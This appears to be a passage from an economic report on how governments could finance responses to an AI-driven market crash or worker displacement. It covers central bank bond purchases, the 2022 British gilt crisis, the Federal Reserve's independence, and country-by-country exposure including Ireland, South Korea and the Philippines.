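The labour share has been falling slowly for decades. Bastani and colleagues cite studies that found the share of company income paid to workers worldwide fell by about 5 percentage points between 1975 and 2012, or 0.1 to 0.2 points a year. Their main scenario would therefore compress several decades of change into one shock. In the United States, workers received about 54% of the output of non-farm businesses in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest share since the official series began in 1947. AI can explain little of this decline, which started long before companies used it widely.

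Early evidence of displacement by AI mostly concerns young workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records and found in 2025 that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by more than a tenth relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen. The Yale Budget Lab found no clear disruption in the economy as a whole that year. AI systems have become much more capable since then, so these findings are a weak guide to 2027.

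The labour share is hard to measure. Bastani and colleagues count the income of self-employed people as capital income, although much of it pays for their work. When they treat two thirds of this income as labour income, Greece drops from second to twenty-third among EU countries ranked by how much their deficits rise. Ireland's figures are also unreliable because multinational companies report profits there that they earn elsewhere.

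Better data on what happens to displaced workers would do the most to narrow the range of cost estimates. Tax and unemployment insurance records show how long people stay out of work and what they earn afterwards. If governments linked those records to data on which employers had adopted AI, they could see within a year or two whether displaced workers were taking months or years to recover. To improve revenue estimates, tax authorities could publish how much tax AI companies and their shareholders pay, and in which countries.

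Data cannot determine how generous the support should be. For 17 million people, the difference between the two Yale support levels is $627 billion a year, more than twice the tax lost on their wages.

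## Whether central banks could support government borrowing in a crisis

A central bank can make borrowing cheaper for its government and keep the bond market working when private investors stop buying. It does this largely by creating money, so how much it can help depends on whether people trust it to control inflation afterwards.

### The tools

Central banks generally pass their profits to the treasury, so economists often combine the two institutions' accounts. Their combined liabilities to the private sector are the bonds that private investors hold, banknotes, and reserves, which are commercial banks' deposits at the central bank. Reserves earn roughly the central bank's policy rate, so their cost changes as soon as that rate does.

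In a slump, central banks usually cut the policy rate first. Interest on reserves falls at once and new short-term government borrowing becomes cheaper, but existing long-term bonds keep their old rates.

The central bank can also lend to banks that cannot borrow elsewhere. It credits the borrowing bank's account with new reserves and takes bonds or other assets as collateral. The state loses money only if the bank fails and the collateral is worth less than the loan. Such lending helps the government indirectly, because banks that can borrow don't have to sell off their government bonds.

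If the bond market stops working, the central bank can buy bonds from investors who need cash immediately and sell them later. In March 2020, investors around the world tried to sell even US Treasuries, and the Federal Reserve bought more than $1 trillion of them in about five weeks.

Central banks also buy long-term bonds on a large scale to lower long-term yields, which is called quantitative easing. They keep these bonds for years. The sellers put much of the money into other long-term assets, which raises the prices of those assets and lowers their yields. The two kinds of purchase are easy to confuse in practice. For example, the Federal Reserve kept buying for almost two years after the panic of March 2020 ended.

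| Tool | What the central bank acquires | What it owes in return | Effect on the combined state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate cut | Nothing | Nothing new | Cheaper reserves and short-term debt |
| Loans to banks | A loan with collateral | New reserves | Little, if the banks repay |
| Emergency purchases | Bonds, for weeks or months | New reserves | A gain or loss when it sells the bonds |
| Large-scale purchases | Bonds, for years | New reserves | Floating-rate debt replaces fixed-rate debt |

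### Why purchases do not remove the cost

Suppose the treasury has sold a ten-year bond for $100 at 5%, and the central bank buys it when the policy rate is 4%. The treasury still pays $5 a year, now to the central bank, which pays $4 in interest on the reserves it created to buy the bond and returns the remaining $1 to the treasury. In the combined accounts of the treasury and central bank, $100 of reserves has replaced the bond. The state therefore pays $1 a year if the policy rate falls to 1% and $7 if it rises to 7%, instead of the fixed $5 it would have paid on the bond. The purchase saves money only if the policy rate averages less than 5% over the ten years.

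The Federal Reserve lost about $114 billion on this swap in 2023 and $78 billion in 2024, because it had bought bonds when yields were very low and then raised its rate above 5% to fight inflation.

Central bank bond purchases would make governments that already borrow for short periods more exposed to rising interest rates. In the earlier example of a government with 30% of its debt due within a year, a one-percentage-point rise in rates cost about 0.3% of GDP in the first year. If the central bank has also bought longer-term bonds worth 20% of GDP, the cost rises to 0.5% of GDP.

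A central bank could stop paying interest on reserves, but this would act much like a tax on commercial banks. The banks would also try to lend the reserves out at any rate above zero, which would push down short-term interest rates regardless of inflation. Banknotes pay no interest either, but people want to hold only a limited amount of them.

Central bank purchases of government bonds protect the government if investors refuse to refinance its debt. The central bank pays with reserves, which banks can transfer to one another but cannot, as a group, redeem for something else. If people no longer want to hold so much money, they spend it or buy foreign currency, which causes inflation or a falling exchange rate instead of a default.

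### Why the result depends on trust

A ten-year yield of 5% might consist of a 2% real return, 2% for expected inflation and a 1% risk premium. If a central bank's bond purchases halve the risk premium, the yield falls to 4.5%. But if investors take the purchases as a sign of fiscal dominance and start to expect 3% inflation, the yield rises to 5.5%. The central bank can buy more bonds to hold the yield down, but that would confirm investors' fears.

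BIS economists studied what happens when investors lose confidence in public finances. They looked for episodes since 2010 in which government bond yields rose while yields on high-grade corporate bonds fell, which suggests that investors were worried about the government and not about inflation or interest rates in general. On average, the currency fell and price pressures increased for about a year. After that, tighter credit weakened demand, and output and inflation declined.

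These effects were larger where the central bank was passive, which the study defines as keeping its interest rate below inflation for at least six of the next eight months. So keeping rates low to help the government may have made them worse. But the estimates are imprecise, and passive central banks may have had less credibility to begin with.

Households seem to reason similarly. In surveys that the BIS cites, people who were told that public debt was high expected more inflation, especially if they doubted the central bank's determination to fight it.

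The United States had a small example of the problem in August 2026. Kevin Warsh, whom President Trump had appointed Federal Reserve chairman earlier that year, sounded relaxed about inflation after the July meeting, and long-term yields rose to a 19-year high. The Treasury then announced that it would increase its buybacks of long-term bonds from $2 billion to at least $4 billion per operation, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *What the Treasury’s Buyback Surprise Says About the Bond Market* reports. If the Treasury pays for buybacks with short-term debt, it replaces long-term debt with short-term liabilities, as a central bank does when it buys long-term bonds.

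The amounts were tiny next to a $32 trillion market, but Brooks (2026) writes in *The New Treasury-Fed Accord Takes Shape* that the announcement increased fears that the government would artificially cap yields. Brooks credits a tougher speech by Warsh on 28 August with containing the rise in long-term yields. Any success was brief, since the ten-year yield was higher again by mid-October, though oil prices and strong growth also pushed it up.

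### Who holds government bonds now

Central banks have been reducing their holdings of government debt. In advanced economies, the share held by domestic central banks fell from 27% in 2021 to 17% in 2025, according to the BIS, while the share held by investment funds, insurers, pension funds and other non-banks rose from 44% to 53%.

Hedge funds matter more than their size suggests because they do much of the trading and use borrowed money. They usually borrow through repos, in which a fund sells a bond and promises to buy it back soon at a slightly higher price. The lender can protect itself by lending less than the bond is worth, and the difference is called a haircut. About 70% of the dollar repos that hedge funds negotiate directly with lenders have no haircut. If lenders suddenly ask for a 2% haircut, a fund with $100 billion of bonds has to find $2 billion or start selling bonds.

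Such sales can raise a government's borrowing costs even without new information about its budget. In the BIS model described earlier, turmoil shrinks fiscal space by making the interest rate rise faster as debt grows. Turmoil also removes the discount on interest rates that governments get in calm markets. If that discount is half a percentage point and debt is 100% of GDP, losing it eventually adds 0.5% of GDP a year to interest costs.

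This is different from the self-fulfilling panic that worries Rogoff and the IMF. A believable promise to buy bonds can end a panic among investors who have money to lend and are holding back only because they fear others will not lend. If the usual buyers have run out of money or reached their risk limits, a promise may not be enough, and the central bank may actually have to lend money or buy bonds.

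The BIS estimates that when US public debt is high, the Treasury market has a 3.8% chance of stress on the scale of 2008 within three months, compared with 0.3% when debt is low. The data begin in 2011 and contain very few severe episodes, so the finding that the risk is greater when debt is high is more believable than the exact percentages.

The BIS expects investors to change their minds about public finances more often and more abruptly. It also expects central banks to have to rescue bond markets more often, which encourages funds to borrow more and governments to postpone difficult decisions.

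Interest rates also become a less predictable way of controlling inflation when public debt is high. A rate rise normally reduces spending, but it also increases the interest the government pays to bondholders, who spend some of it. In a study of 11 euro-area countries between 2001 and 2020, a rate rise lowered inflation less where public debt was 120% of GDP than where it was 60%. A central bank with a heavily indebted government may therefore need larger rate rises to reduce inflation by the same amount.

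### The British bond crisis of 2022

On 23 September 2022 the British government announced tax cuts worth about £45 billion a year, without the usual independent forecast. Inflation was about 10%. The yield on 30-year government bonds, called gilts, rose from about 3.8% the day before the announcement to above 5% on 28 September, and the pound briefly fell to a record low against the dollar.

Pension schemes had put money into liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which borrowed to buy more long-term gilts than the schemes could afford outright. Suppose a fund has £100 of its own money, borrows £200 and buys £300 of gilts. If gilt prices fall by 10%, the gilts are worth £270 and the fund's own money shrinks to £70. To bring its holdings back to three times its own money, the fund has to sell £60 of gilts, leaving £210. A 10% fall in price therefore makes it sell more than a fifth of its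 gilts, which lowers the price of the gilts other funds hold.

The Bank of England had been about to start selling gilts it had bought in earlier crises. On 28 September it postponed the sales and offered to buy up to £5 billion of long-term gilts a day until 14 October. The 30-year yield fell by about a percentage point that day. The Bank later raised the daily limit and added inflation-linked gilts, but it refused to extend the deadline, even though yields were climbing back towards 5%. It bought £19.3 billion of gilts in total, less than a third of the £65 billion it had first allowed for, and had sold them all by January 2023 at a profit of more than £3 billion.

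According to research cited by the BIS, forced sales pushed gilt prices as much as 7% below where they would otherwise have been. The Bank's purchases dealt with those sales but could not make the tax cuts affordable. The government dismissed its finance minister on 14 October, and his successor cancelled most of the tax cuts three days later. By the end of the month, the 30-year yield was below 4%. In November the Bank raised its policy rate from 2.25% to 3%.

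The BIS calls the operation a blueprint because it was narrow and had a clear end. The operation also shows that a central bank can buy bonds while inflation is high if investors believe the purchases will stop. But the Bank of England supported the bond market for only 13 trading days, and a government dealing with an AI crash might want help for years. If the Bank of England had promised to keep buying until the tax cuts were paid for, investors would probably have reacted very differently.

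### The European Central Bank's conditional promises

Euro-area governments share the European Central Bank (ECB), so its support for one government exposes the others to possible losses. The ECB has responded by attaching conditions to that support.

In late July 2012 Spain's ten-year yield was above 7.5%, partly because investors feared that the euro would break up. The ECB's president, Mario Draghi, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the currency, and in September the bank announced a bond-buying programme called Outright Monetary Transactions. It allowed the ECB to buy unlimited amounts of a country's bonds with one to three years left to run, but only if the country accepted reforms set by the European rescue fund. By the end of the year Spain's yield had fallen to a little over 5%, although the ECB had not bought any bonds under the programme.

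The ECB created another programme, the Transmission Protection Instrument, on 21 July 2022, the day it raised interest rates for the first time in 11 years. Italy's ten-year yield had risen above 4% in June. The bank wanted to raise rates across the euro area without some countries' borrowing costs rising much faster than others'. Under the programme, it can buy a country's bonds if their yields have risen more than the country's economy and budget justify. The country must also comply with EU budget rules, have sustainable debt and avoid severe economic imbalances. The ECB made no purchases under this programme in its first three years either.

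Both programmes worked as promises, which cost nothing as long as investors believe them. However, a government whose own policies caused its yields to rise might not qualify. The programmes are also less suited to an AI crash, because they protect a single country whose yields have risen above the rest, whereas a crash would hit all members at once. The ECB would then need to buy bonds across the euro area, as it did in the pandemic, when it authorised up to €1.85 trillion of purchases.

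### Interest rates and inflation in December 2026

The energy shock and the AI boom have put central banks in a weak position to help. In September the Federal Reserve raised its rate for the first time since 2023 (Revell, 2026, *Federal Reserve hikes interest rates for first time since 2023*). In October it voted 10 to 2 to keep the rate at 3.75% to 4%. The two dissenters, who wanted another rise, were Lisa Cook and Beth Hammack (Central Banking, 2026, *Fed holds rates as Warsh cuts number of meetings*). Investors expect a rise to between 4% and 4.25% on 9 December and have priced in two more in 2027 (Brooks, 2026, *How Will Markets Trade the Fed?*). The ECB and the Bank of Japan have also raised rates.

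*Will the Fed Blink?* (Sri-Kumar, 2026) reports that US consumer prices rose by 3.8% in the year to October on the Federal Reserve's preferred measure, and by 3.3% excluding food and energy. The policy rate is therefore almost equal to inflation. A slightly lower rate or slightly higher inflation would make the Federal Reserve passive by the BIS study's definition.

Long-term yields suggest that investors still expect inflation to fall. The ten-year yield was about 5% in early December. If inflation stayed at 3.8% for the whole decade, buyers would earn only about 1.2% a year after inflation, a low return when so many borrowers are competing for their money. This evidence is indirect, since yields also reflect demand for safe assets.

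### The dispute over the Federal Reserve's independence

President Trump has repeatedly demanded lower interest rates, and in August 2025 he tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of the Federal Reserve's seven governors. He accused her of committing mortgage fraud before she joined the board, which she denies. No president had previously tried to remove a governor in the institution's 113 years, according to *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (Rugaber, 2026).

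On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that Cook could stay at the Federal Reserve while her case continued. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that the court upheld the law that lets a president dismiss a governor only for cause. *Supreme Court says Trump can't fire Fed governor* (Mueller, 2026) reports that on the same day the court voted 6 to 3 to remove similar protection from the heads of other independent agencies.

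The court did not decide whether the accusation against Cook amounts to cause, and said Trump could try again if he gave her notice and a chance to respond. In October the White House set up a committee of three Trump appointees to hear the case. On 17 November Cook refused to attend the committee's December hearing, and her lawyer called the committee a cover for a decision already made, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). Administration officials have said they may go ahead without her.

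Cook has only one of the 12 votes on interest rates, so replacing her would not change policy by itself. What counts as cause for dismissing a governor matters much more. If a president could dismiss any of them over a disputed accusation, all seven governors, who hold a majority of the votes, would have reason to worry about their jobs when they voted.

So far the pressure has not produced lower rates. Warsh led the September increase against the president's wishes, and the committee approved it unanimously. The Justice Department also dropped an investigation of Warsh's predecessor, Jerome Powell, after a judge threw out its subpoenas (Rugaber, 2026, *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up*). But raising rates in a strong economy is a fairly easy test of the Fed's independence. The pressure would be much greater if the government had just borrowed 10% or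 20% of GDP for a backstop and a one-point rise in rates added hundreds of billions of dollars to its interest bill.

### How much room different shocks would leave

The Federal Reserve turned to easier policy after trouble in financial markets in 2001, 2007, 2016 and 2019. Inflation was persistently below target in the last two cases, but it has now been above target for nearly six years (Irwin 2026, *What a wobbling stock market means for Fed rate hikes*). By late November the Nasdaq had been as much as 18% below its peak. The economist Tim Duy, whom Irwin quotes, thought then that markets would have to fall considerably further to prevent rate rises in January and March.

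A deep crash would solve much of this problem by lowering inflation. As a rough guide, suppose inflation starts at 3.8% and falls by 0.3 percentage points for each 1% of lost output. In the middle case of the earlier estimate for an AI crash, output falls by 2.5% and inflation drops only to about 3%, so the Federal Reserve could cut rates but might hesitate to cut them far. In the high case, output falls by 8% and inflation drops to about 1.4%, which would justify cutting rates to zero. The true effect of lost output on inflation is very uncertain, but on these assumptions the central bank is most constrained in a moderate crash, when the government needs its help least.

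If short-term rates fell four percentage points from today's level, a government with debt at 100% of GDP, 30% of it due within a year, would save about 1.2% of GDP a year by refinancing the maturing debt with short-term debt. That is close to the annual cost of the middle case. If rates fell by only one point, it would save 0.3% of GDP a year.

An energy shock at the same time would leave central banks less room to support government borrowing, because oil can stay expensive while the rest of the economy shrinks. Central banks often ignore a temporary rise in energy prices, but that is harder after six years of missed inflation targets. A falling currency would have a similar effect. If imports make up 14% of US spending and a third of a 10% fall in the dollar is passed on to shoppers, overall prices rise by about half a percent. The effect would be larger in countries that import more,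 and larger still if the currency fell because investors doubted the government.

Central banks can do least about a displacement shock. Low rates and bond purchases help a government through a few bad years, but they cannot replace a tax base. If the central bank bought all the bonds needed to fund generous support for 17 million displaced workers, it would create reserves worth about 31% of GDP in ten years. The state would owe interest on those reserves at the policy rate, which could rise early if AI speeds up growth. Investors would also have good reason to doubt that the purchases were temporary.

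### Signs that trust is intact or lost

The most useful evidence would come in the hours after a central bank announced bond purchases. Economists can estimate the inflation investors expect five to ten years ahead by comparing the yields of ordinary and inflation-linked bonds. If long-term yields fell, expected inflation stayed near the target and the currency held steady, the central bank would still have its credibility. If investors expected lower policy rates but long-term yields rose and the currency fell, they would be expecting fiscal dominance. Comparing government bonds with the safest corporate bonds, as the BIS study did, would help rule out other explanations.

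A single day's market movements could be misleading, because forced sales can produce the same movements for a while. The Bank of England faced this problem when it had to judge how much of the rise in yields came from the funds' sales and how much from the budget. A slower but more reliable test is whether the central bank sells the bonds once trading has recovered and raises its rate if inflation requires it, even when the treasury objects.

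Officials' statements before a decision are weaker evidence, but investors watch them. According to Sri-Kumar, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent declined in October to call further rate rises a mistake, but by 22 November, after technology shares fell, he was warning that the Federal Reserve might tighten too much. In early December Trump said that Warsh had telephoned to tell him the economy was in great shape, which Brooks took as confirmation that a rate rise was coming. Such contacts will look harmless if the Federal Reserve raises its rate anyway, but far less so if it cuts rates during a bond sale while inflation is still close to 4%.

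## Which states could respond and which could not

How well a state could respond to an AI shock depends mostly on four features: the currency it borrows in, whether it controls its central bank, how exposed it is to AI through shares, exports or jobs, and whether AI income arises where the state can tax it. Even a trusted central bank is of little use to a government that borrows in a foreign currency. The table compares six groups of states. Debt is gross government debt in 2025 as a percentage of GDP, except for Ireland.

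| Group | Debt | Currency and central bank | Main exposure | AI income it can tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 123.9 | Dollar, own central bank | Shares worth 226% of GDP | Large, but lightly taxed |
| Large euro members | Germany 62.9, Spain 100, Italy about 137 | Euro, shared central bank | Wages that pay for public services | Small |
| Ireland | 58.5% of modified national income (2026) | Euro, shared central bank | Company tax from a few firms | Large, but it could move or shrink |
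| Chip exporters | South Korea about 53, Taiwan about 25 | Own currency and central bank | Exports of chips and servers | Large in a boom |
| Service exporters | India about 81, Philippines about 63 | Own central bank; about a third of Philippine debt is in foreign currency | Office jobs serving foreign clients | Small |
| Low-income developing countries | 48.2 | Much of the debt is in foreign currency | Foreign lending and commodity prices | Very small |

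Debt ratios are a poor guide to how much each of these groups could do. Low-income countries owe less than half as much as the United States relative to GDP, yet they could do the least.

### The United States, its states and its cities

The US federal government has the largest exposure to a crash and the greatest ability to respond. Central banks worldwide keep more than half of their currency reserves in dollars, and foreign shareholders would bear part of any fall in American shares. If AI succeeds, most of the companies that profit will be American. Britain and Japan also borrow in currencies they control, but they have fewer AI profits to tax.

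American states cannot create dollars, and all of them except Vermont have some legal requirement to balance their budgets. The rules generally cover running costs such as schools, health care and prisons, but states can still borrow for roads and buildings. In a downturn, income and sales tax receipts fall and more people qualify for Medicaid. A state then has to cut spending, raise taxes or use its savings, usually within a year or two. Cities face much the same limits. After the 2008 crisis, state and local governments cut more than 700,000 jobs over about five years, which offset part of the federal stimulus.

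An AI crash would reduce revenue most in places that depend on taxing investors or data centres. California's income tax revenue fell by about a quarter in one year after the dot-com bust. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, gets around a third of its revenue from them. Much of that third comes from a tax on computer equipment, which loses value quickly, so revenue would fall within a few years if owners stopped replacing it.

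States have more in savings than they did before 2008. Their rainy-day funds hold roughly $160 billion, and they spend about $1.3 trillion a year from their general budgets. If revenue fell by 10%, the savings would cover the gap for a little over a year, though some states have saved far less than others. Congress can prevent state budget cuts by sending money, as it did in 2020 and 2021 with about $500 billion in flexible aid to state and local governments. But its 2025 tax law moved some of the cost of food assistance onto the states, so a slump would now cost them more.

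### Euro members that cannot issue their own currency

A euro member can lose access to bond markets in a way that the United States cannot, because the European Central Bank attaches conditions to its promises to buy a single country's bonds. Germany could borrow heavily before this became a concern, but Italy and France would reach that point much sooner.

In *Irish public finances buck a worsening European trend*, McNamara expected wider deficits and higher debt to stop European governments from giving as much support during the energy shock as they did after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

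These countries would probably suffer less than the United States from a fall in share prices, since their households own fewer shares. A displacement shock is the greater danger for them, because they rely on taxing wages and much of the profit from AI would go abroad.

### Ireland as a worked case

Ireland is unusual among euro members because it already collects a great deal of tax from technology companies. No other country has such detailed public estimates of how an AI crash would affect it.

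Multinationals' profits inflate Irish GDP, so economists use modified gross national income (GNI*), which removes most of this distortion. The government expects a surplus of €6.7 billion in 2026, or 1.9% of GNI*, according to *Irish Economy and Public Finances* (2026) by the NTMA, the state's debt agency. But officials class much of the corporation tax as a possible windfall, and without that part the budget would have a deficit of €12.1 billion.

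The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council's *Pre-Budget 2027 Statement* (2026) finds that three companies, Eli Lilly, Microsoft and Apple, probably paid almost half of Ireland's corporation tax in 2025. Eli Lilly, which makes weight-loss medicines, paid 18%, which implies that Microsoft and Apple paid almost 30% between them. When taxes on their staff's income and spending are included, multinationals in three sectors provide almost €3 of every €10 Ireland collects in tax and social insurance, as The Irish Times' *Ireland’s reliance on multinationals extends ‘far beyond’ corporation tax, warns watchdog* (2026) reports.

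In July 2026 the Irish finance department estimated how a fall in AI shares would affect modified domestic demand, which is spending in Ireland excluding some investment by multinationals. A 10% fall in American share prices would reduce this demand by 1.6% and a 20% fall by about 3.25%, through lower household wealth, tighter credit, less investment by multinationals and weaker exports (The Currency's *Budget 2027 and the best laid plans* gives the fullest account). If the effect stayed roughly proportional for larger falls, halving American share prices would cut Irish demand by about 8%.

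Under the rule that each 1% of lost output worsens the budget balance by 0.4% of GNI*, the department's estimated 3.25% loss of output would cost the state about 1.3% of GNI*, or €5 billion, in 2027. If Microsoft and Apple also paid half as much tax as expected, the state would lose nearly €6 billion more. The total of about €11 billion would slightly exceed the €9.5 billion surplus that the government forecasts for that year, and Ireland could easily borrow the difference.

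Ireland would find it much harder to cope if the whole windfall disappeared. In 2025, the Central Bank of Ireland modelled that loss together with a 20% fall in multinational investment, and projected a deficit of €17.7 billion, or 4%, by the end of the decade, according to The Irish Times' *US tariffs could punch €18bn hole in public finances* (2025). An AI crash alone would be unlikely to eliminate the whole windfall, because demand for medicines does not depend on AI.

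The Currency questions the size of the windfall. Officials calculate it by assuming that corporation tax would have grown in line with GNI* since 2014 and counting everything above that as at risk. Many multinationals have since built factories and data centres and hired staff in Ireland, which makes them less likely to leave. The new global minimum tax of 15% may also bring in more than the government expects. These are good reasons to worry less about companies moving their profits elsewhere, but factories and data centres would not protect tax revenue if the profits themselves fell.

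Ireland's two reserve funds held about €20 billion in mid-2026. Most of the money is in the Future Ireland Fund, which is meant for the costs of ageing and other long-term pressures from 2041. Only the smaller Infrastructure, Climate and Nature Fund can support spending when the economy or the public finances deteriorate sharply. The government could change the law to use the rest. After 2008, it changed the law to put about €20 billion from a pension reserve into failing banks.

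The government is now saving less of its windfall and plans to spend €7 of every €8 it collects in corporation tax between 2027 and 2030. The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council (2026) warned the finance minister that after 2027 the state would have to borrow to make some of its planned payments into the funds. Payments made with borrowed money give the state more to use in a crisis but also increase its debt, so they do little to improve its net position.

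Ireland has relied too heavily on revenue from a boom before. It had budget surpluses and gross debt of only about 24% of GDP in 2007, but much of its revenue came from a housing boom. Within three years it needed a rescue from the IMF and its European partners, mainly because of its banks. Its banks are safer now, and it would start with net debt of about 40% of GNI*, so it could probably afford to respond to a moderate AI crash. An opinion piece in The Irish Times, *There is little indication we have a plan for what to do*, argues that official reports describe the risk in detail without explaining how the government would respond.

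### Chip exporters

South Korea and Taiwan have much lower debt than the United States and control their own currencies, so they could afford large deficits. But an AI crash would reduce their exports, profits and tax revenue at the same time. AI hardware and related products already account for more than a tenth of world trade in goods, according to IANS. In Taiwan, chips, computers and other electronics made up more than two thirds of exports in 2025.

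Corporate tax revenue can fall quickly. During an earlier slump in memory chips, South Korea's fell from about 104 trillion won in 2022 to 63 trillion in 2024, a loss of roughly 1.6% of GDP. A small cut in tax rates and a weak domestic economy also contributed. Although its debt was low, the government covered part of the 2023 shortfall with money from a foreign-exchange fund instead of borrowing more. As in the European austerity of the 2010s, the government limited its response out of caution, before lenders forced it to.

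Taiwan has shown that it can move money to households quickly. In late 2025 it used part of its extra tax revenue from the boom to pay every resident NT$10,000, or about $320.

The more serious risk for South Korea is a shortage of dollars. In 2008 the won fell sharply as foreign investors left and Korean banks struggled to renew their dollar loans. South Korea now has about $400 billion in foreign reserves and Taiwan has about $600 billion. These would help both countries support their banks and currencies while their governments borrowed at home.

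### Service exporters

In India and the Philippines, the main danger is that AI displaces workers. India's technology and outsourcing industry employs almost 6 million people and exports services worth more than $220 billion a year. The Philippine industry employs about 1.9 million people in call centres and other office work and earns about $40 billion a year, or 8% of GDP. If American companies replaced these workers with AI, the savings and profits would arise mostly in the United States, where neither government could tax them.

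The Philippine government would lose little company tax, because it already gives outsourcing firms generous tax breaks. It would lose more tax revenue from workers spending less. Its unemployment insurance pays half of a worker's insured salary for at most two months, so spending on benefits would hardly rise and households would bear most of the loss.

The larger threat to the Philippine budget is a fall in the peso. If the industry lost half its foreign earnings, the country would have less foreign income to pay for imports, by 4% of GDP a year, and the peso would probably fall. Debt is 63% of GDP and a third of it is in foreign currency, so a 20% rise in the peso price of dollars would add about 4 percentage points to the debt ratio.

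India borrows almost entirely in rupees, much of it from domestic banks that must hold government bonds. It is therefore unlikely to lose its lenders, but interest already takes about a quarter of government revenue. It could pay for a temporary programme much more easily than for permanent support.

### Low-income states with foreign-currency debt

AI has had little direct effect on most low-income economies. Georgieva warned in October that the boom was largely bypassing many countries, IANS reports. Low-income economies would still suffer in a crash, because investors in rich countries would become unwilling to lend to them. The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* (2026) finds that foreign funds and other non-bank investors in emerging markets react more strongly to global risk than domestic investors do.

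Suppose a country has debt of 48% of GDP and two thirds of it is in foreign currency. If dollars become 25% more expensive in local money, debt rises by 8 points of GDP before the government has spent anything on a response. Its central bank may then have to raise interest rates to defend the currency. During the pandemic, low-income countries managed extra spending and tax relief of only about 3% of GDP, compared with 25% in the United States.

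Cheaper oil would help countries that import it, while exporters of copper and other metals used in data centres would lose revenue. AI could also help governments collect tax. Moody's, a credit-rating agency, cites IMF data suggesting that revenue could rise by up to 1.3% of GDP in countries with weak enforcement. But this would require investment in computer systems and trained staff, so a government could not count on the extra revenue in a crisis.

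### Governments that have invested in AI themselves

Some states would lose money in a crash as investors, not only as tax collectors. Moody's warned in February 2026 that publicly backed AI projects create "indirect but potentially material" risks for public finances, as Bove (2026), in *Before AI gains materialize*, reports. Spending that governments label as AI is usually a fraction of 1% of GDP. The larger sums are in state companies and investment funds:

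| Country | Investment | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| China | 5 trillion yuan ($722 billion) by state electricity grids | 4% |
| Qatar | $20 billion by the sovereign wealth fund | 9% |
| South Korea | A state fund for AI, chips and other high technology, over five years | 5.7% |

How much a government could lose depends on what it has bought. Chinese households and factories could use the new power lines even if data centres did not. Qatar's project is large for its economy, but its sovereign wealth fund has assets worth more than twice the country's annual GDP. South Korea's position is more worrying because the country's exports and tax revenue depend on the same kinds of asset that its fund holds. If the fund invested the full amount and half were lost, that would be almost 3% of GDP, although private investors are expected to bear part of the loss.

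Moody's also warned that lost taxes on labour could equal or exceed the revenue gained from AI. A government that borrowed to invest in AI could then have a weaker budget even if the project succeeded.

### Help from abroad

A government that cannot borrow from private lenders may be able to borrow from other states. The main sources of such loans differ greatly in size and purpose.

| Source | Approximate size | Who can use it | Purpose |
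|---|---|---|---|
| IMF loans | $1 trillion in total | 191 member countries | Loans over several years, usually with budget conditions |
| IMF loans on easy terms | $3.6 billion a year | Poorest members | Cheap or interest-free loans |
| Federal Reserve swap lines | No fixed limit for five central banks | Canada, Britain, Japan, Switzerland, euro area | Dollars for banks, for up to about three months |
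| Chiang Mai Initiative | $240 billion | South-East Asia, China, Japan, South Korea | Emergency dollars |
| European Stability Mechanism | €500 billion, over €400 billion unused | Euro members | Loans with conditions |

In a swap, the Federal Reserve gives a foreign central bank dollars in exchange for its currency, and the two reverse the trade later at the same exchange rate. The foreign central bank lends the dollars to its own banks and bears the loss if they fail to repay. Lending through swap lines reached about $580 billion in 2008 and $450 billion in 2020. South Korea received temporary lines in both crises, but India, the Philippines and Taiwan received none. Taiwan is also not a member of the IMF, so it depends on its own reserves. Swap lines can stop a banking panic, but they don't pay for unemployment benefits or replace lost tax revenue.

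IMF loans can support a budget, but a country can normally borrow at most twice its quota, or membership contribution, in one year and six times in total. For the Philippines, that is about $6 billion a year and $17 billion in all, or 1.2% and 3.5% of GDP. The IMF can make exceptions, and has lent much more to Argentina. The IMF also tends to require austerity, as it did in the crises that Romer and Romer studied.

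The IMF could help several medium-sized countries at once, but not most of the developing world. Emerging and developing economies other than China produce about $28 trillion a year. If countries with a quarter of that output each needed 10% of GDP, the bill would be $700 billion, which is within the IMF's total capacity. If countries with half of that output needed the same share, the bill would be $1.4 trillion. The IMF has already lent part of its money, and another part is credit lines that member governments must agree to activate, possibly while dealing with the same crash at home.

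The European Stability Mechanism has a similar limit. Its unused money could replace private lenders for about a year for either Italy or France, but not both, because each sells roughly €300 billion or more of medium- and long-term bonds a year. In a wider crisis, the euro area would depend on the European Central Bank or new joint borrowing. EU members agreed in 2020 to borrow up to about €800 billion for a recovery fund, but its main programme makes its last payments at the end of 2026. Another pandemic scheme, which lent 19 countries €98 billion to keep workers on payrolls, has already closed.

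Almost none of this money is meant for permanent job loss. The EU does have a fund that helps workers retrain after mass layoffs, including those caused by automation. Its budget is about €30 million a year in 2018 prices, which would give a million displaced workers €30 each.

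## What preparation would add to the capacity to respond

Governments could prepare for an AI shock by borrowing less now, limiting how much banks and funds can lose, improving their benefit and tax systems, or holding assets and debts whose value changes in a shock. The value of each measure depends on which shocks it helps with, how much capacity it adds, how soon it works and what it costs if no shock comes. The table gives rough answers for the United States.

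| Measure | In a crash | In a displacement shock | Possible size (% of GDP) | Time needed | Cost if no shock comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the deficit by 4% of GDP over ten years | Helps | Helps | Debt 2 points lower after three years, 22 after ten | Many years | Slower growth for a while |
| Limit borrowing by funds | Helps | Helps slightly | Up to 14, if it prevents a financial crisis | One to three years | Dearer credit |
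| Modernise benefit payments | Helps | Helps | Up to 0.3 a year in avoided fraud | Two years or more | Very small |
| Wage insurance and training | Helps | Helps if there are jobs | Costs 0.3 to 0.4 a year each | About a year | Small |
| Raise company tax from 21% to 28% | Revenue falls sharply | Helps | 0.3 a year | About a year | Less investment |
| 5% value-added tax | Revenue holds up | Helps | 1 a year | Several years | One-off price rise |
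| 10% token tax that covers business use | Little effect | Helps | 0.2 a year | Unknown | Dearer AI |
| Fund holding AI shares worth 10% of GDP | Loses 5 | Gains 10 | See previous columns | Years | Investment risk |
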